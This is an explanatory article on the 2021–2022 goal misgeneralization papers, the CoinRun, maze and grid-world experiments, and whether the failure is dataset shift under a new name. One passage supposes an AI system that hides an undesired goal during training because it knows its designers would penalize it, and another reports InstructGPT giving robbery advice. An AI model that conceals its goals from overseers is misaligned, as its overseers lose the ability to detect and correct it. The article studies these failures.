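# How the early goal misgeneralization papers cited dataset-shift research and how that field received them

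## The papers and the research on shifting data they drew on

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a machine learning system, in situations unlike those it trained on, keeps its skills but uses them towards a goal its designers did not intend. Two groups of AI safety researchers described this failure in papers from 2021 and 2022, and people have disagreed since about how new it was. Some see a distinct danger that earlier work had overlooked, while others see a familiar problem that statisticians and machine learning researchers had long studied as dataset shift, meaning any difference in distribution between the data a system learns from and the data it meets in use.

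The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. An agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns its reward by reaching a coin at the far right. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a forum post by jbkjr (a username) and Langosco (2021), describes what happened when their team trained an agent this way and then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged competently, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. During training, getting the coin and getting to the end had always earned the same reward.

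The agent learned by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error in which a system adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The reward is a number assigned to what happens by a rule the designers wrote, here a positive number for reaching the coin. Training produces a policy, a rule that turns each observation into an action. In the altered levels, the policy alone determined the actions, and the reward for the coin no longer corrected them.

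### Dataset shift and covariate shift

Textbook machine learning methods assume that training and test data follow the same distribution. In *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, a 2009 collection of chapters, Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues dropped that assumption. Their opening example is a spam filter that takes a few years to build, by which time the spam may have changed.

Write $x$ for an input, such as a photograph or a game screen, and $y$ for the correct output. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define dataset shift as any difference between the joint distributions in training and testing:

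$$P_{\text{train}}(x,y) \neq P_{\text{test}}(x,y)$$

The joint distribution is a product, $P(y\mid x)\,P(x)$. The factor $P(x)$ describes how often each input turns up, and $P(y\mid x)$ describes which output goes with it. Covariate shift changes only how often the inputs turn up:

$$P_{\text{train}}(x) \neq P_{\text{test}}(x), \qquad P_{\text{train}}(y\mid x) = P_{\text{test}}(y\mid x)$$

If photographs of cows come from pastures in training and from beaches in testing, that is covariate shift, because the correct label is still "cow". If the owner of a spam filter decides that newsletters now count as spam, $P(y\mid x)$ has changed, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call concept shift. The definition of covariate shift is still in use. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) uses the same two formulas and adds that the best possible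 classifier stays the same in theory.

In the first chapter of Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, Amos Storkey explains that covariate shift does no harm to a model that has captured the true $P(y\mid x)$. It does harm when the model is too simple to express the true rule, because the model then fits best where the training inputs were common. In a later chapter, Takafumi Kanamori and Hidetoshi Shimodaira correct for this by weighting each training example by $P_{\text{test}}(x)/P_{\text{train}}(x)$, so that inputs common in use count for more. The weights cancel the bias when there is enough data, but they make the estimates noisier when there is little.

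Weighting would not have helped the CoinRun agent, because levels with the coin in the middle had probability zero in training and so there were none to give more weight to. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) identifies a related gap in the theory. Where training and test inputs do not overlap, the training data do not determine the rule for $y$, so any measure of how far $P(y\mid x)$ has shifted is ill-defined there. In CoinRun, one can fill this gap with the rule in the game's code, which gives a reward for reaching the coin wherever it is. Under that rule, moving the coin looks like covariate shift. But the agent had no access to the code and saw only levels where the coin was at the end.

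### The cow on the beach

The best-known example of what goes wrong comes from image recognition. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) imagine a neural network that learns to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in its training photographs stand in green pastures, and most of the camels stand in deserts. The network learns to label green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels, so it fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches. The link between grass and cows is a spurious correlation, which they describe as one that we do not expect to hold in the future as it did in the past.

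That thought experiment was based on real photographs. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows three pictures of cows with the labels that a commercial tagging service gave them. The service labeled a cow in a pasture "cow" with 0.99 confidence, but "cow" was not among its top five labels for the two pictures taken by the sea.

The paper's main evidence comes from wildlife cameras in the American Southwest rather than from the three pictures, which prove little. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on images from some camera locations and tested it on the same kinds of animals, both at those locations and at new ones. It mislabelled 19% of the images at the familiar locations and 41% at the new ones. When they cropped each picture to the animal, the error rates dropped to 8% and 20%, but the rate at new locations was still more than double. The background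 therefore probably mattered, but it can hardly have been the only cause of the errors, since lighting and camera type also varied between locations.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, grouped cases like these under one name. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. As a simple example, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. Every star was in the top right or bottom left of its image, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images of the same kind, but did no better than chance when position no longer predicted the shape.

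A network could also have solved that task by shape, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. No test on similar images can distinguish these rules. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule is intended is "in the eye of the beholder", although people normally go by shape. The result resembles CoinRun, where the agent also learned a position instead of an object.

Machine learning researchers use the term underspecification when several rules fit the training data equally well but behave differently in use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) examines this problem. The term refers to the situation, not to a bad rule the network may learn. Which rule a network learns depends partly on chance and partly on its inductive biases, the tendencies towards some solutions over others that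 come from its architecture and training method.

In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) proposed invariant prediction as a way to choose among the candidates. If someone intervenes on the inputs, a causal model generally predicts as well as before, while a non-causal one can predict very badly. They therefore take data from several experimental settings and keep every model whose predictive accuracy holds steady across them. With high probability, the causal model is among those they keep.

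Arjovsky and colleagues wanted to do the same with neural networks and raw pixels. Suppose 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand in green pastures, and 90% in another. The link between cows and pastures is strong in both countries, but its strength varies, which is a reason to distrust it. Researchers usually shuffle all their data together before training, which hides this variation.

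A small example from the same paper has three variables:

$$X_1 \sim N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y = X_1 + N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 = Y + N(0,1)$$

Here $X_1$ is a cause of $Y$, and $X_2$ is an effect of it. The task is to predict $Y$ in two environments, one with $\sigma^2 = 10$ and one with $\sigma^2 = 20$. A regression on $X_2$ alone gives a coefficient of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\tfrac{1}{2})$, which is about 0.95 in the first environment and 0.98 in the second. A regression on both variables puts most of its weight on $X_2$, and its coefficients also change between environments. Only the regression on $X_1$ alone gives the same coefficient, 1, in both. If someone sets $X_2$ to a million, every rule that uses $X_2$ fails badly, while the rule based on $X_1$ predicts as accurately as before.

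Invariant risk minimization makes this idea into a training objective. It seeks a representation $\Phi$ of the input such that one classifier $w$, placed on top of it, is the best choice in every training environment $e$ at once:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi) \ \text{ for all } e$$

where $R^e$ is the average error in environment $e$. For the cows, $\Phi$ might strip out the colour of the background. The exact problem is very hard to solve, so in practice researchers minimize the error plus a penalty for departures from invariance.

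*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) challenges the central promise of invariant risk minimization and notes that even a truly invariant predictor need not have the same error in every environment. Researchers still use the method. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) applies it to shortcuts in text classification and states its key assumption, that the spurious correlations vary across the training environments. That assumption did not hold in CoinRun, where the coin lay at the end of every training level, so comparing levels could not have shown that reaching the end was the wrong goal.

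### Who works on these problems

Statisticians and machine learning theorists developed the research on dataset shift. Many of them also work on domain adaptation, the problem of making a model trained in one setting work in another. In his chapter in Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, Shai Ben-David looks for a representation that makes training and test data appear similar but keeps enough information for prediction. Causal inference researchers study which relations still hold after an intervention. A separate group studies generalization in reinforcement learning, often by testing agents on game levels they have not seen. One of that group's benchmarks is Procgen, a set of games with levels generated by a program, which includes CoinRun.

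These groups borrow from one another. The philosopher David Corfield already argued in the 2009 collection that anyone transferring expectations from one domain to another should look for robust causal mechanisms.

Researchers who study shifting data have not agreed on a vocabulary, so a new name in this area is weak evidence of a new problem. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found half a dozen other names for dataset shift in the literature, among them "changing environments" and "fracture points", and called the inconsistency "a disservice to the field". Geirhos and colleagues wrote that shortcut learning was "not a novel phenomenon" and listed learning under covariate shift among the older terms for it.

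### From a 2019 report to the papers of 2022

AI safety researchers came to the coin example from a different concern. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, worried about trained systems that themselves search for ways to achieve some objective, which they named mesa-optimizers. Such a system might do well in training while pursuing a different objective from the one its designers intended. In a new situation, they wrote, "its capabilities might generalize while its objective does not". Their toy example is an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Given blue doors and other red objects, it might head for the doors or for whatever is red. Mikulik, who co-wrote the report, developed the point that August in a short note, *2-D Robustness* (2019), which proposed measuring robustness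 along two axes, roughly capabilities and alignment, instead of one. He argued that more robustness is not always better, since a system that gets confused in a new situation may be safer than one that competently pursues the wrong objective. He admitted that nobody yet had an obvious way to measure either axis.

Neither text reported an experiment on such an agent. Jack Koch, Lauro Langosco, Jacob Pfau, James Le and Lee Sharkey set out to run one as a team at the 2021 AI Safety Camp, a programme for collaborative research on AI safety. They released a preprint in May 2021, and the forum post followed on 23 June. In the post, jbkjr and Langosco contrasted the failure they described with the kind usually discussed in the literature on out-of-distribution robustness (how well systems cope with data from a distribution other than the training one). They hoped that the examples would convince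 researchers in that field above all.

The work reached dataset-shift researchers through the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main venues. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey) was presented at a workshop of the 2021 conference. The team then rewrote the paper with David Krueger, who had worked on invariant prediction. He joined after the preprint, proposed the formal definition and had a large part in the writing. The new version, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco di Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), appeared at the main conference in July 2022. Both abstracts describe the failure they study as a type of out-of-distribution robustness failure.

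The ICML paper changed the preprint's term "objective robustness failure" to "goal misgeneralization". It thanks Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, for proposing the new term. Shah had still used the old one in June 2021, in a comment under the forum post. The paper explains that the change was meant to avoid confusion with reward misspecification, in which the designers write a flawed reward rule and the system scores highly on it while doing something they did not want. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, scores poorly on a rule that has nothing wrong with it. The confusion presumably arose because "objective" can mean either the designers' rule or the agent's apparent aim.

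Shah, Krakovna and colleagues announced *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) on DeepMind's website on 7 October 2022, in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*. *Goal Misgeneralization* extended the idea from reinforcement learning to any learning system, and its examples included a large language model. It also placed the idea within the older research on shifting data by describing goal misgeneralization as "a strict subset of generalization failures" that excludes cases where the system simply breaks.

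## The case that goal misgeneralization was a new finding

The case for novelty starts from the difference between a system that stops working and one that keeps pursuing the wrong goal. Langosco di Langosco and colleagues wrote that earlier work had "typically focused on capability generalization failures", in which an agent does nothing sensible once conditions change. In their conference talk, they illustrated this with a CoinRun agent whose view of the game they had corrupted by changing the contrast. Such an agent may die or get stuck, and it scores badly. An agent that runs past a misplaced coin also scores badly, so a researcher who records only the score cannot tell the two failures apart.

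Like Mikulik, they thought the competent failure might be more dangerous, because an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can use its skills to reach "arbitrarily bad states". Shah and colleagues extended the argument by imagining two future AI systems, one that does what its designers intend and another that has an undesired goal but is smart enough to know that its designers would penalize it for acting on that goal. Both behave the same way in training, so a reward that favours only the intended behaviour could produce either. This part of the case is hypothetical, as neither team's experiments involved deception.

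The ICML paper also gives a reason for studying the problem in reinforcement learning. When an image classifier labels a cow on a beach as a camel, it is hard to say whether the classifier lacked a capability or had the wrong goal. In reinforcement learning, capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works, such as how far a jump carries, and goals to understanding what earns reward, so an agent can get one right and the other wrong.

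### CoinRun

Langosco di Langosco and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to train their CoinRun agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which ended the level. The result held across ten training runs with different random seeds.

The number of levels matters to the argument because an agent trained on only a few tends to memorize sequences of moves, which stop working as soon as the level changes. Procgen was designed to teach agents skills that transfer, and the CoinRun agent did learn such skills, but the coin's position never varied during training.

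To see how much variation in position would prevent the failure, the team trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Randomizing it in just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, to about a third of its earlier frequency by one reader's estimate from the 2021 version of the graph. More randomization reduced it further. Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of each training level was also enough for the agent to learn to collect it wherever it was.

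The team would argue that these results don't show the problem is minor, because the remedy works only if the designers already know which two features to separate. In CoinRun, they knew because they had designed the experiment around those features.

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes, so the graph also includes a baseline for how often an agent touches a coin it cannot see. Even the agents that had always found the coin at the end of the level missed it less often than this baseline predicts. The coin therefore had some influence on them, and the statement that the agent "generally ignores the coin completely" is slightly too strong. The team counted deaths and stuck agents on levels like those used in training, and counted missed coins on the altered levels, so the graph does not directly show how often agents died or got stuck when the coin had moved. The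 videos do show them dodging obstacles competently.

### Mazes, keys and chests

The CoinRun result might have been a quirk of one game, so the team built three more tests. In a maze game, they trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was somewhere else, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained more agents with the cheese placed at random in a region around that corner, using a larger region for each successive agent. The agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, which the team found "somewhat surprising". With the larger regions, the corner no longer perfectly predicted reward, so the training data contained evidence against the wrong goal.

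In the other maze experiment, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so it could not rely on position. It then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where the path to the gem went through the red line, so it had generalized by colour instead of shape. The training reward does not determine which choice is correct, and the team wrote that this is goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted lines.

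Later work supports the idea that agents make such choices in an orderly way, but not the preference for colour. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in small mazes, most of them on two different objects in turn. They then tested every agent on all 276 pairs of objects from a set of 24. Training had only involved one object at a time, so the agents could have chosen erratically. For each agent, Brown and Young used some of the pairs to fit a score for each object, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. That is good evidence that an agent can have something like a stable ranking of goals in situations it never trained on. But shape influenced these agents more strongly than colour,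 so the 89% in the earlier maze probably reflects that network and those objects, not a general rule.

In the last of the three tests, keys and chests, an agent collects keys and uses them to open chests. Only opening a chest earns reward, and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key the agent collected let it open another chest. During testing there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, even though it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it had already collected.

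The keys-and-chests experiment differs from CoinRun because the agent learned to value a means to the reward. It is also the least clear-cut of the experiments, because the team's description of the learned goal, collecting as many keys as possible "while sometimes visiting chests", is loose enough to fit many kinds of behaviour.

### The actor and the critic

The team also examined the CoinRun agent's internals. PPO trains an actor, which chooses actions, together with a critic, which estimates future reward from the current screen. The actor learns from the critic's estimates during training but does not use them to choose actions.

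Across 950 images from different stages of levels, the critic's value estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and highest when the agent was touching the end wall. Whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. One might suspect, then, that the actor was sound and had simply learned from a critic with inaccurate value estimates.

The team then made the end wall permeable. An actor that pursued what the critic valued should have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Instead, the agent passed through and kept moving right in all 114 episodes where it reached the wall. So the actor had learned something like "move right", while the critic had learned something like "be at the wall", and neither had learned "get the coin". The team called the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". This means that even a critic with perfectly correct values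 would not guarantee an actor with the right goal.

This is one of the more original findings in the paper, since it concerns how a particular training method produces the failure. The team also needed a way to tell goals from reflexes, because moving right and jumping over whatever is in the way is so simple that one could call it a reflex.

### What makes a wrong goal likely

The team gave two necessary conditions for the failure. The training environment must be diverse enough to produce skills that carry over to new situations. There must also be a proxy, a different reward that correlates with the intended one in training but not later. They considered both conditions easy to meet, because almost every real task needs varied training and complex environments contain many proxies.

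There is a strong reason to treat goal misgeneralization separately from failures of capability. Making an agent's skills more robust prevents it from breaking down in new situations, but also helps to meet one of the conditions for goal misgeneralization, which is that the agent remains competent while pursuing the wrong goal.

The conditions do not guarantee the failure, which also depends on inductive biases. The team expected agents to prefer proxies that are simpler to learn than the intended goal, or denser, meaning that agents achieve them more often along the way. They compared this to human evolution. Natural selection favours having descendants, but people mostly care about food, love and other things that were correlated with having descendants in the past and are much easier to pursue directly.

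*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves part of this mathematically: approximately optimizing average reward over the training levels, the usual objective, permits goal misgeneralization, while approximately optimizing minimax expected regret does not. If few training levels expose the wrong goal, an agent can pursue it and still have an average close to the best possible. Training for minimax expected regret instead tries to minimize the agent's largest expected shortfall from the best achievable reward, so a rare level on which it does badly counts in full. In grid-world experiments, the usual averaging method again produced goal misgeneralization. Regret-based methods were more robust, although they did not always find the minimax solution.

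### Agents and devices

The ICML paper distinguishes a goal from a reflex using a method from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). *Agents and Devices* starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a system by its mechanics and explaining it by what it wants. A falling stone is easier to predict from Newton's laws than from a wish to reach the ground. For a network that plays Go, a mechanical description is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at the game of go" is short and predicts a lot. This holds even if the network doesn't look ahead and only reacts to the board. The method compares how well the two descriptions fit the behaviour and makes no claim about planning or desires inside the system.

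Orseau and colleagues turn this into a calculation. Write $\tau$ for a trajectory, the record of what the system observed and did. For each possible goal $R$, one works out how probable $\tau$ would be if the system were pursuing $R$. In a grid of squares, this means finding the best moves towards a given square and assuming that the system makes one of them with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and some other move with probability $\varepsilon$. Since nobody knows how error-prone the system is, one averages over all values of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1. The result is $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)$. Averaging again over all the goals, each weighted by its prior probability $\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$, gives the agent mixture:

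$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$$

The alternative is that the system is a device, which follows a fixed table of reactions. One such table might make it turn right whenever there is a wall in front of it and otherwise go straight on. With $d$ for a device and $\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$ for its prior probability, the device mixture is:

$$p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

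Langosco di Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization with these two quantities. A policy undergoes it if its reward in the new environment is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ holds on average for the trajectories it produces there. They call the reward the designers trained on the intended objective. The one the policy appears to optimize is its behavioural objective, and they infer it by Bayes' rule:

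$$\eta_{\text{agt}}(R\mid\tau) \propto p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$$

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a system takes 20 steps by the shortest route to one of 300 squares, and only one move is best at each step. The prior probability of that goal is 1/300, and averaging $(1-\varepsilon)^{20}$ over all $\varepsilon$ gives 1/21. The agent mixture therefore gives the trajectory a probability of at least 1/6,300, or a negative log probability of at most about 8.7. Picking 20 moves at random from four directions would produce the same route with probability $4^{-20}$, a negative log probability of 27.7. A lower negative log probability means that a description predicts the behaviour better.

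The team tested the definition on a grid of 20 by 20 squares with four kinds of trajectory. They reported these scores and probabilities:

| Trajectory | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
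| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The last column follows from the other two if one begins by considering agents and devices equally likely. With $a$ for the agent score and $d$ for the device score, and with natural logarithms as in Orseau and colleagues, Bayes' rule gives:

$$p(\text{agt}\mid\tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)+p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)} = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,a-d}}$$

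For the capability failure, $a-d = 72-69 = 3$, so the probability is $1/(1+e^3)$, or about 0.047. The published figure is 0.0674, which corresponds to a difference of 2.63. Rounding can account for this, because if 72 and 69 are rounded to whole numbers, the true difference could be anything from 2 to 4, which gives a probability between 0.018 and 0.12. For goal misgeneralization, the difference is 15.9 in the other direction, so the odds are about eight million to one in favour of an agent.

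The verdict on the capability failure is the weaker of the two. In that case, the system moved at random for 50 steps unless it crossed a route it knew. Fifty random choices among four moves have a negative log probability of 69.3, so neither description predicted the behaviour better than guessing, and the device description scored only slightly better than the agent description. Orseau and colleagues got a similar result for a random walk of 100 steps. The agent description scored 144.11 and the device description 141.64, with a probability of 0.08 that the system was an agent.

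The comparison of mixtures classifies three of the four rows as agents, including the two in which the system reached the intended goal. It therefore identifies goal-directed behaviour, and the low reward is needed to show that the goal was wrong. The test was also easy, because Langosco di Langosco and colleagues constructed the trajectories themselves instead of taking them from a trained network. They drew the shortest path to the place where the goal used to be, for example, to match what they had seen in the maze experiments. The test shows that the definition gives sensible answers in clear cases, but it leaves open whether the CoinRun agent's run to the right would count as a goal or a reflex, because nobody calculated the mixtures for CoinRun.

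### DeepMind's definition and its five examples

To cover systems of every kind, Shah and colleagues begin their definition with a scoring function, which measures how well a system does what its designers intend. A system is capable of a task in a given setting if a little tuning would make it do the task well there, such as a better prompt or a small amount of extra training. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does well by that goal without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization then occurs when three things are true in the test setting:

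- The system is capable of the intended goal.
- Its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal.
- Its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

Unlike Shah and colleagues' definition, the ICML definition does not require the system to be capable of the intended goal, and this difference could affect whether the standard example, CoinRun, qualifies. The ICML paper's introduction suggests that the CoinRun agent "might not recognize the coin when it is positioned elsewhere". If so, and if the agent could not quickly learn to recognize it, Shah and colleagues would attribute the failure to missing capability. Their definition has the practical advantage of not requiring a choice of priors over goals and devices, but applying it requires judging how much tuning counts as a little.

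Shah and colleagues came across one of their five examples in earlier DeepMind work on cultural transmission, or learning by following others. An agent in a simulated 3D world had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. It trained alongside an expert bot that always visited them in that order, and learned to follow it. Then the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order. Shah and colleagues found that the agent kept following and did far worse than a policy that moved at random. The agent's observations included its rewards, so in principle it could have used them to detect that it was losing points.

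This example supports the claim about harm better than CoinRun does. A CoinRun agent that misses the coin runs out of time and scores zero, whereas the agent that followed the anti-expert used its navigation skills to collect penalties. An incompetent agent would have collected them less efficiently.

The team built two further examples in grid worlds. In one, an agent earned a point for each apple and lost a point when a monster caught it, unless it had picked up a shield. A monster that touched a shielded agent disappeared, along with the shield. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, so monsters were usually present and shields were useful. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent kept collecting many shields after all the monsters had gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes switched almost entirely to apples.

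In the other grid world, an agent earned reward for chopping down trees and never stopped learning. It learned to chop as fast as possible and wiped the trees out, although it would have earned more by cutting them sustainably. The trees eventually grew back, and the agent learned not to overcut them. If the designers had made extinction permanent, the agent could not have recovered. There was no separate test phase, and the agent caused the unfamiliar situation itself by becoming good at chopping.

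The remaining two examples use language models. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind model, a prompt with ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as $x+y-3$. Each example had two unknowns, and the model asked the user for their values before answering. Gopher then correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns. When there were none, it still asked a question, such as "What's 6?", before answering. It behaved as if asking the user a question were part of the goal. Gopher learned the task entirely from the prompt, with no change to the network, so the failure does not depend on reinforcement learning or even on further training.

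The other language model was InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it would still give detailed advice on how to rob a grocery store. The DeepMind team conceded that this example was hard to classify. OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, so some of them might have rewarded such answers. In that case the problem would be the reward, not how the model generalized. OpenAI's researchers guessed that the raters would have disagreed.

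### What the teams claimed, and what they conceded

Neither team claimed to have thought of the problem first. Langosco di Langosco and colleagues wrote that Hubinger and colleagues and Mikulik were "perhaps the first to make such a distinction explicitly". They claimed a formal definition and experiments as their own contribution. The abstract calls the experiments "the first empirical demonstrations of goal misgeneralization", and the discussion calls them "the first explicit examples of goal misgeneralization in deep RL [reinforcement learning] systems". They also wrote that this failure "has not been the focus of any previous academic work", which leaves open that other researchers had run into such behaviour while studying something else.

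Langosco di Langosco and colleagues became more cautious in describing their evidence. They wrote in the conference version that the CoinRun result "demonstrates" that the agent had learned to move right, but changed the verb to "suggests" in a later version. They had always allowed that other goals might explain the same behaviour, and argued that it was enough to show that a plausible wrong goal existed.

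Shah and colleagues built on the paper by Langosco and colleagues, and set out to show that goal misgeneralization "can occur in practical systems" of several kinds. The experiments do not settle whether either paper's definition separates it from ordinary dataset shift.

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" acknowledges that its definition has limited practical use. Choosing a sensible prior over goals is generally hard, and the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments. The division into agents and devices also doesn't fit some systems well, such as a group of agents acting together.

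The researchers also deliberately designed most of their examples. The ICML team altered existing games so that a wrong goal would earn reward in training. The DeepMind team had to adjust the monster game several times. At first the agent ran away from the monsters and ignored the shields, so the team made the monsters faster. Other attempts never produced a clear example. The team had guessed that a language model used to summarizing news might learn the goal of stating facts, and so make up facts when it summarized essays that had none. The model sometimes did, but its behaviour generally looked odd rather than directed at a goal. The cultural transmission agent and InstructGPT did not need such adjustments, although InstructGPT is a doubtful example.

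Neither paper estimates how common the failure is. Shah and colleagues asked other researchers to investigate how likely it is in practice, and opened a public spreadsheet where anyone could submit examples. The spreadsheet can show how varied the cases are but not how often they occur, because it doesn't count the systems that generalized as intended.

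## The case that it was known dataset shift under a new name

A sceptic can accept all of these experiments and still deny that they revealed a new kind of failure. On this view, two rules fit the training data equally well, the training method happened to pick one, and the experimenters then changed the data in exactly the way that would make that rule fail. Dataset-shift researchers had described each of these steps by 2020, so calling the learned rule a "goal" would only be a choice of words.

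### CoinRun in the terms of dataset shift

Compare two policies for CoinRun. One, $\pi_{\text{coin}}$, heads for the coin wherever it is, and the other, $\pi_{\text{right}}$, runs to the end of the level. The coin is always at the end in training, so both policies press the same buttons and collect the same 10 points. Write $R_\ell(\pi)$ for the reward that a policy earns on level $\ell$. On every training level,

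$$R_\ell(\pi_{\text{coin}}) - R_\ell(\pi_{\text{right}}) = 0$$

More training on such levels cannot favour one goal over the other, so the outcome depends on inductive biases. Neither team disputes this. Shah and colleagues begin their account with two settings of a network's parameters that both do well on the training data but differ on the test data. Langosco di Langosco and colleagues concede that underspecification in CoinRun and the mazes makes goal misgeneralization "unavoidable" unless the inductive biases happen to match the intended behaviour. In the 2021 preprint, Koch, Langosco and colleagues granted that it may seem unreasonable to expect the agent to pick out the coin "when the two were indistinguishable during training", but answered that this is what makes the problem hard.

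The tie breaks once some training levels have the coin elsewhere. Let $e$ be the share of levels with a randomly placed coin, and let $h$ be the chance that an agent running right hits such a coin by accident. If neither policy ever dies, $\pi_{\text{coin}}$ earns 10 points on every level, while $\pi_{\text{right}}$ earns $10(1-e) + 10eh$ on average. The expected gain from pursuing the coin is therefore

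$$10 - \big[10(1-e) + 10eh\big] = 10e(1-h)$$

With $e = 0.02$ and an illustrative value of $h = 0.3$, the gain is 0.14 points per level. In 1,000 levels, the agent that runs right meets 20 displaced coins and misses 14 of them, losing 1.4% of the available reward. Yet in the real experiments, randomizing the coin in 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, so a gain of roughly this size was apparently enough to change what most agents learned.

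The sceptic's account explains why the failure shrinks when the training data start to distinguish the two rules, but it doesn't predict how fast. In the cheese maze, agents kept relying on location long after the corner had stopped being a perfect guide to the cheese.

The same numbers show what reweighting can and cannot do. Suppose that every test level has a randomly placed coin. With $e = 0.02$, each randomized training level should get a weight of $1/0.02 = 50$ and each ordinary level a weight of 0, if one ignores the few random coins that land at the end anyway. The weighted gain from pursuing the coin is then $50 \times 0.14 = 7$ points per level, which equals $10(1-h)$, the true gain in the test. The price is that only 2,000 out of 100,000 levels count. As $e$ shrinks, the weights grow and the useful levels become rarer, and at $e = 0$ the weight $1/e$ is undefined. No other weights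 $w_\ell$ would help either, because they would all multiply zero:

$$\sum_\ell w_\ell\,\big[R_\ell(\pi_{\text{coin}}) - R_\ell(\pi_{\text{right}})\big] = 0$$

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, describe the same limit for imitation learning, in which a system learns by copying an expert's recorded actions. Their correction works if there is a fixed limit on the ratio of how often the learner meets any situation to how often the expert did. If the learner can reach situations the expert never visited, that ratio is infinite, and a learner that cannot copy the expert perfectly needs fresh guidance from the expert to recover. Both teams reduced the failure in CoinRun in a comparable way, by training on levels with the coin somewhere else.

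Reweighting can also fail when the training data cover every input. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) gives a route-choice example in which something the learner cannot see influenced the demonstrated choices. When that influence changes, the learned rule $P(y\mid x)$ is wrong however the inputs are weighted. The flaw barely shows in training, where two such policies score 0.721 and 0.688 against the expert's 0.750. CoinRun has no such hidden influence. The agent can see the coin and the rule for reward stays the same, so the sceptic can attribute the failure specifically to training levels that did not cover the test.

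### Underspecification and shortcuts

D'Amour and colleagues had already distinguished two ways a model can come to rely on the wrong thing. In one, which they call a structural failure, the most accurate predictor in training has to use the misleading feature. For example, doctors sometimes draw on the skin around a lesion they believe is cancerous. If their judgement rests on information that the photograph doesn't contain, a classifier that uses the ink will be more accurate than one that looks only at the lesion, until it has to classify photographs without ink.

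In an underspecified failure, a good rule would have done just as well in training as the one the model learned, but the data don't contain enough information to single it out. D'Amour and colleagues connect this to "a lack of positivity". In causal inference, positivity is the requirement that every relevant combination of circumstances has some chance of appearing in the data. The CoinRun training levels plainly violate it, because none of them has the coin in the middle.

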